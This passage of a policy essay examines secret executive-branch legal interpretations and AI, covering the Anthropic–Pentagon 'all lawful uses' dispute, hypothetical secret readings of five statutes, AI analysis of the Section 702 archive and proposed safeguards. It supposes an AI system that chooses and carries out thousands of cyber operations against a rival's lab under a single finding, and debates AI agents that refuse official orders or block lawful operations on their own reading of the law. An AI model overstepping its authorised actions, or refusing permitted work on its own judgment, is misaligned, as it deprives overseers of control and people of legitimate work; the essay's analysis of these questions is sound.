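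Public accounts mention no statute behind the Force. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* relays a Wall Street Journal description of its charter, under which the group must review AI risks and the government's current channels for reporting hacks and other incidents. It must also recommend how to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Its report is due within 120 days, which would be February 1, 2027, if counted from the announcement. Someone will have to decide what the existing authorities allow, and OLC often answers such questions.

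The Force is not an AGI project. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not function as a research laboratory. The Force's name comes from an executive order of September 29 that told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and to propose a federal definition, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. In November, the Pentagon renamed its AI office under the same order without changing its programs, The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reported. The Justice Department has a separate task force that coordinates law enforcement involving AI and serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

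Outsiders may have trouble following the Force's work. If it only advises the president, FOIA probably does not cover its own files. That is because the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in 1993 that a Reagan task force of senior officials was not an agency under FOIA.

No published document or press account about these bodies describes a classified AGI project or a secret legal opinion about one. This is only weak evidence that neither exists, because in 2004 the public record contained nothing about Stellar Wind.

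### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Private companies build the most advanced American models, so the government's contracts with them already raise the question of which law governs military AI. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." The undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

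Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Its objection to surveillance was partly legal. It told the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address." On this view, the company could want to prevent a lawful use.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's leaders on February 24 and gave them three days to accept it. He said that if they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. They refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalized in early March under two statutes.

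OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. It said the contract allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its AI to independently direct autonomous weapons. The excerpts it published tied those limits to existing law and Pentagon policy, and after criticism it added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would keep control of its safety software and involve employees with security clearances. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He runs a competitor, but much in the published terms did depend on how officials interpreted the cited laws.

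The Pentagon's position has a serious argument behind it. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a post in which Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company." Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, argues that commanders cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but have no comparable power over a company's usage policy. In its March decision, the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the California court declined to say who should decide which uses are safe, because that was a question of public policy.

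The courts have issued mixed rulings on the punishment. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that the company did not fit the first statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this law does not require a malicious motive, so a reasonable fear that Claude might refuse a task during an operation was enough. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malice.

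Some of the evidence behind that fear was thin. Lin's order describes one set of refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and how Anthropic worked promptly to resolve the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version after delivery. The appeals court relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and the possibility of later updates.

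Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that companies could not keep safeguards if the Pentagon could designate them over any safeguard it disliked, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed a rehearing on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, but the court had not announced a decision by December 3.

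The Pentagon has not softened its position. On November 20, Emil Michael, its research chief and a member of Clayton's Force, said that Anthropic's terms barred "weapons development" and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much broader than the two in Lin's account of the negotiations.

### Why "lawful" includes secret law

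Neither court had to decide what "lawful" means. An agency that signs such a clause will apply the law as the executive branch understands it, including OLC opinions and FISA Court orders that the company has never seen.

Suppose an AI company had signed an "all lawful uses" contract in 2007, and the NSA had then used its model to trace contacts through the phone records database. A FISA Court order authorized the collection, so the NSA would have called the use lawful. The company's lawyers could have read Section 215 carefully and still not known what they had agreed to. The same kind of contract signed in 2002 would have covered the analysis of Stellar Wind intercepts, because the Attorney General had certified that program.

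According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal." He may well have meant it, but no general statute defines mass surveillance. An official could give the same assurance while an AI model read messages that the government had collected under Section 702, because the official would call that foreign intelligence analysis.

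Anthropic's two limits have a similar weakness. Lin found that they were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so officials would judge in private whether a use counted as mass surveillance. An explicit limit still helps if a violation comes to light, because a court or the public could then find that officials had broken the contract even if OLC had approved what they did.

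An AI company that asked in advance to see the government's classified legal interpretations might be refused. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, but a clearance only makes its holder eligible to read secrets, and the government decides who needs to know each one. A lawsuit might also fail. In *General Dynamics* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent judges from resolving a contract claim, they should generally grant neither side relief.

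### Hypothetical readings of five existing rules

The legal interpretations below are hypothetical. They apply the methods of Yoo, Bybee and the FISA Court to rules an AGI project might rely on. No public evidence shows that anyone in the government has adopted them.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president give priority to contracts he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense," and allocate "materials, services, and facilities." Presidents mostly use it to have companies fill the government's orders first for things they already make. In a secret opinion, government lawyers could interpret "services" to include training a new model, or supplying an existing one without its safeguards, and "facilities" to include a company's data centers.

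The published regulations generally let a supplier refuse an order for an item it does not supply, so OLC would have to argue that Claude without limits is the same item as Claude with them. The company would receive the order, though perhaps not the opinion behind it. It would have less reason to fight the order because the act protects a company from liability for complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Congress must renew most of the act's powers periodically, which gives its committees a regular chance to ask how officials interpret them.

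The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. Such data is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. In 1979 a federal judge relied on the act to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although the writer had worked from public sources.

Lawyers could conclude that a model able to work out a bomb design contains restricted nuclear weapons data. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would then be secret, and so might research on how to build a similar model. The argument would be much stronger for a model trained on weapons data than for a general one, since physics textbooks also help people work out designs and are not secret. The Energy Department would know about this interpretation, as would any company it ordered to restrict access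 to a model. Other researchers might not know, but the rule could bind them too, whereas most secret law binds only officials.

**Special access programs** are classified programs whose access rules "exceed those normally required" for information at the same level. The Pentagon may not "initiate" one until it has notified the defense committees in Congress and 30 days have passed. A secret opinion could hold that adding AGI work to an existing program does not count as initiating one. The Defense Secretary can also leave sensitive details out of the regular reports and give them only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. If the Pentagon relied on such an opinion and also limited its reports this way, about eight legislators might see a budget line grow without learning why.

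**Covert action.** By law, the president must make a written finding before the government secretly tries to influence "political, economic, or military conditions abroad." He must report it to the intelligence committees, or at least to the Gang of Eight. Traditional military activities are exempt, and in 2018 Congress declared that these include secret military operations in cyberspace.

Suppose an AI system broke into a foreign laboratory and corrupted the training of a rival model. OLC could treat this as a military cyber operation, which would not need a presidential finding. The Pentagon would notify the armed services committees instead. That reading is close to what Congress wrote. OLC could go further and say that one finding, with the goal of delaying a rival's program, covers every operation the AI system later selects. The president would then approve a goal, and the AI system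 would choose the actions, perhaps thousands of them. That would fit badly with a law that requires him to determine that an action is necessary.

**Intelligence "collection."** Executive Order 12333, the main directive on intelligence activities, lets agencies collect information about Americans only under procedures approved by the Attorney General. The definition of "collection" therefore affects when those procedures apply. Under the Pentagon's 1982 rules, information counted as collected only once an employee received it for official use, and electronic data only once it had been processed into intelligible form. Under the 2016 rules, information is collected when an agency receives it, unless it only passes momentarily through the agency's computers.

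An AI system could read a stream of messages in seconds, keep a risk score for each sender and discard the text. Lawyers could say that the agency never collected the messages, but the scores it kept would be judgments about people based on what they wrote. Clapper defended his 2013 answer to Wyden partly by comparing collection to taking a book off a shelf and reading it. If a machine does the reading, that comparison doesn't settle whether collection has occurred. The Attorney General would know about the procedures, but might not know how agency lawyers were applying one exception.

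### An AI model reads the Section 702 archive

Suppose an intelligence agency instructs an AI model to read every stored Section 702 message and list the people in the United States who appear to be helping a foreign government steal technology. No analyst types an American's name. The agency accurately says it collected every message lawfully.

FISA defines a query as the "use of one or more terms to retrieve" messages. Government lawyers could argue that an instruction to the model is not a search term, and that the model retrieves nothing because, like translation software, it only processes data the agency already holds. They could add that no official picked out any American in advance.

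However, an instruction to the model consists of terms, and the agency runs it to find particular Americans and their messages. The model also singles out people whom nobody had a recorded reason to suspect, which is what the 2024 law was meant to control. If the FISA Court did rule in March 2026 that narrowing a foreign target's messages to those involving one American is a query, it would be hard to explain why searching everyone's messages for suspicious Americans is not.

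It may be harder to say how many queries the agency has run. Suppose the archive contains messages from 200,000 Americans, of whom 100 are helping foreign governments. The model finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 199,900, or 1,999 people, so its list has 2,089 names.

| How the lawyers count | Queries about Americans |
|---|---|
| Nobody entered an American's name | 0 |
| The instruction is one query | 1 |
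| Each person on the list is a query | 2,089 |
| Each person whose messages the model read is a query | 200,000 |

Depending on the definition, one instruction could add nothing to the FBI's yearly total (7,413 in 2025) or add many times that number. About 4 percent of the people on the list would be guilty, although a supporter could say the model correctly clears 99 percent of innocent people. The list could still have high intelligence value, since it would give investigators 90 real suspects and they might need only a few hours to rule out each of the others.

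The rules also depend on which agency runs the model. The 2024 law requires the FBI to record a reason for a query and get a supervisor's approval. If the NSA ran the model and sent the FBI a list of leads, the FBI could open inquiries without running a query itself. The NSA has its own court-approved rules for searching for Americans, and its lawyers would have to decide whether those rules apply to the model.

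Those lawyers, and the engineers who decide what the software records, would make the first decision. Justice Department overseers might review it later if they learned of the tool. A judge would review it only if the government described the tool in its yearly application or reported it as a possible violation. The FISA Court could then hear from an outside lawyer and issue a ruling, which the government should publish within 180 days. The FBI's filter took a similar path, and the FBI had been using it for some time when overseers found it.

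The company that built the model would have a similar problem. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, and using a model to read the Section 702 archive fits both descriptions.

### Fewer officials, more companies

The earlier programs needed many people. Stellar Wind relied on dozens of NSA employees from the start, and Bush changed it in 2004 when senior officials were ready to resign. If AI systems did most of the analysis, a program could run with far fewer analysts, and each would see less of it. Fewer people could then notice factual errors in a legal opinion, refuse an order, or leak. The boat-strike commanders can already follow a legal conclusion without seeing the opinion behind it, and software could be used with even less explanation.

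On the other hand, the people who can build the most advanced models mostly work for private companies, and some of them have shown that they will object. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) filed another. Companies can also have their lawyers refuse a request before it becomes routine, as one company did in the dispute over who counts as a communications provider.

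No phone company challenged a Section 215 order until after the phone records program leaked in 2013. Anthropic could take its case to the public because the disputed contract terms were not classified, and the government's response showed other companies what might happen if they objected. A company under a classified order might face similar pressure and be unable to disclose it.

Spending on an AGI project would be harder to hide. An AI data center can use as much electricity as a city, and building one involves utilities, chip suppliers, local officials and lenders. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026, and companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose important risks to investors. But since 1977, a company cooperating with the government on a national security matter has been able to obtain a written directive that excuses it from some duties to keep accurate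 books. In 2006, President George W. Bush assigned the president's power to authorize these directives to the Director of National Intelligence.

Visible spending would probably reveal a project's existence before its legal basis. The Manhattan Project employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were helping to make. Neighbors of a data center might know who owned it and how much power it used, but not whether a secret legal opinion allowed its models to read their email.

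### Proposed safeguards and their limits

One proposal is to have a lawyer with a security clearance argue against the government on each major legal question about the project. The FISA Court's panel of outside lawyers is the obvious model, since its members have sometimes won. An equivalent for OLC would have to cover opinions that never go before a judge. The lawyer would need access to the project's engineers as well as its documents, because a lawyer who knows only the agency's description of an AI system has the same problem as Bybee, who knew only the CIA's description of the waterboard. The lawyer could also do little about questions that officials never raised, such as whether a filter counts as a query.

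Congress could require the Attorney General to give the intelligence, armed services and judiciary committees every legal opinion the project relies on within 45 days, as it already does for significant FISA Court rulings. But past committees read about the phone records program for years without stopping it, and the government missed the deadline for publishing the March ruling without any penalty. Congress could strengthen the rule by forbidding the project to spend money under an undisclosed interpretation, just as it already forbids spending on covert action without a presidential finding. Officials would still decide, in secret, whether an email or phone call from OLC counted as an interpretation.

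Contracts could define "lawful" more narrowly, to cover only uses permitted by published statutes, published court rulings or an opinion that the company's cleared lawyers have read. The Pentagon would object that a supplier should not be allowed to read the president's legal advice, and Hegseth's January order leaves officials little room to agree to such terms. A company acting alone would also risk losing the contract to a competitor that asked for less. Congress could remove that risk by imposing the definition on all suppliers.

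Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when someone in government orders them. If an AI system replaced an analyst who might have refused an illegal order, this design could preserve some of the protection the analyst provided. However, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum asks for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable," and officials may see an AI that refuses their orders as defective. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) treats the memorandum's promise of AI use "consistent with" the law as lip service.

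A larger difficulty is deciding whose reading of the law the AI should follow. An AI agent trained only on published law would probably have refused to wiretap without a court order in 2002, since FISA made that a crime. If officials had also given it Yoo's memo and told it that OLC opinions bind the executive branch, it would probably have gone ahead, as the NSA did. An AI that followed its own reading over OLC's could have stopped Stellar Wind, but it could also block a lawful operation because of a mistake in its training. It would also give the company that trained it unelected influence over the law, which is close to the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic.

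A compromise would be to have the AI follow OLC in most cases, but stop when a secret opinion permits something that the published law appears to forbid and refer the question to a judge or an inspector general. Whoever controls the system could retrain it or use a different one, so outsiders would need some way to check which model the agency was running. But the system would be easier to test than an official, because inspectors could give it the facts of 2001 and Yoo's memo and see whether it stopped.
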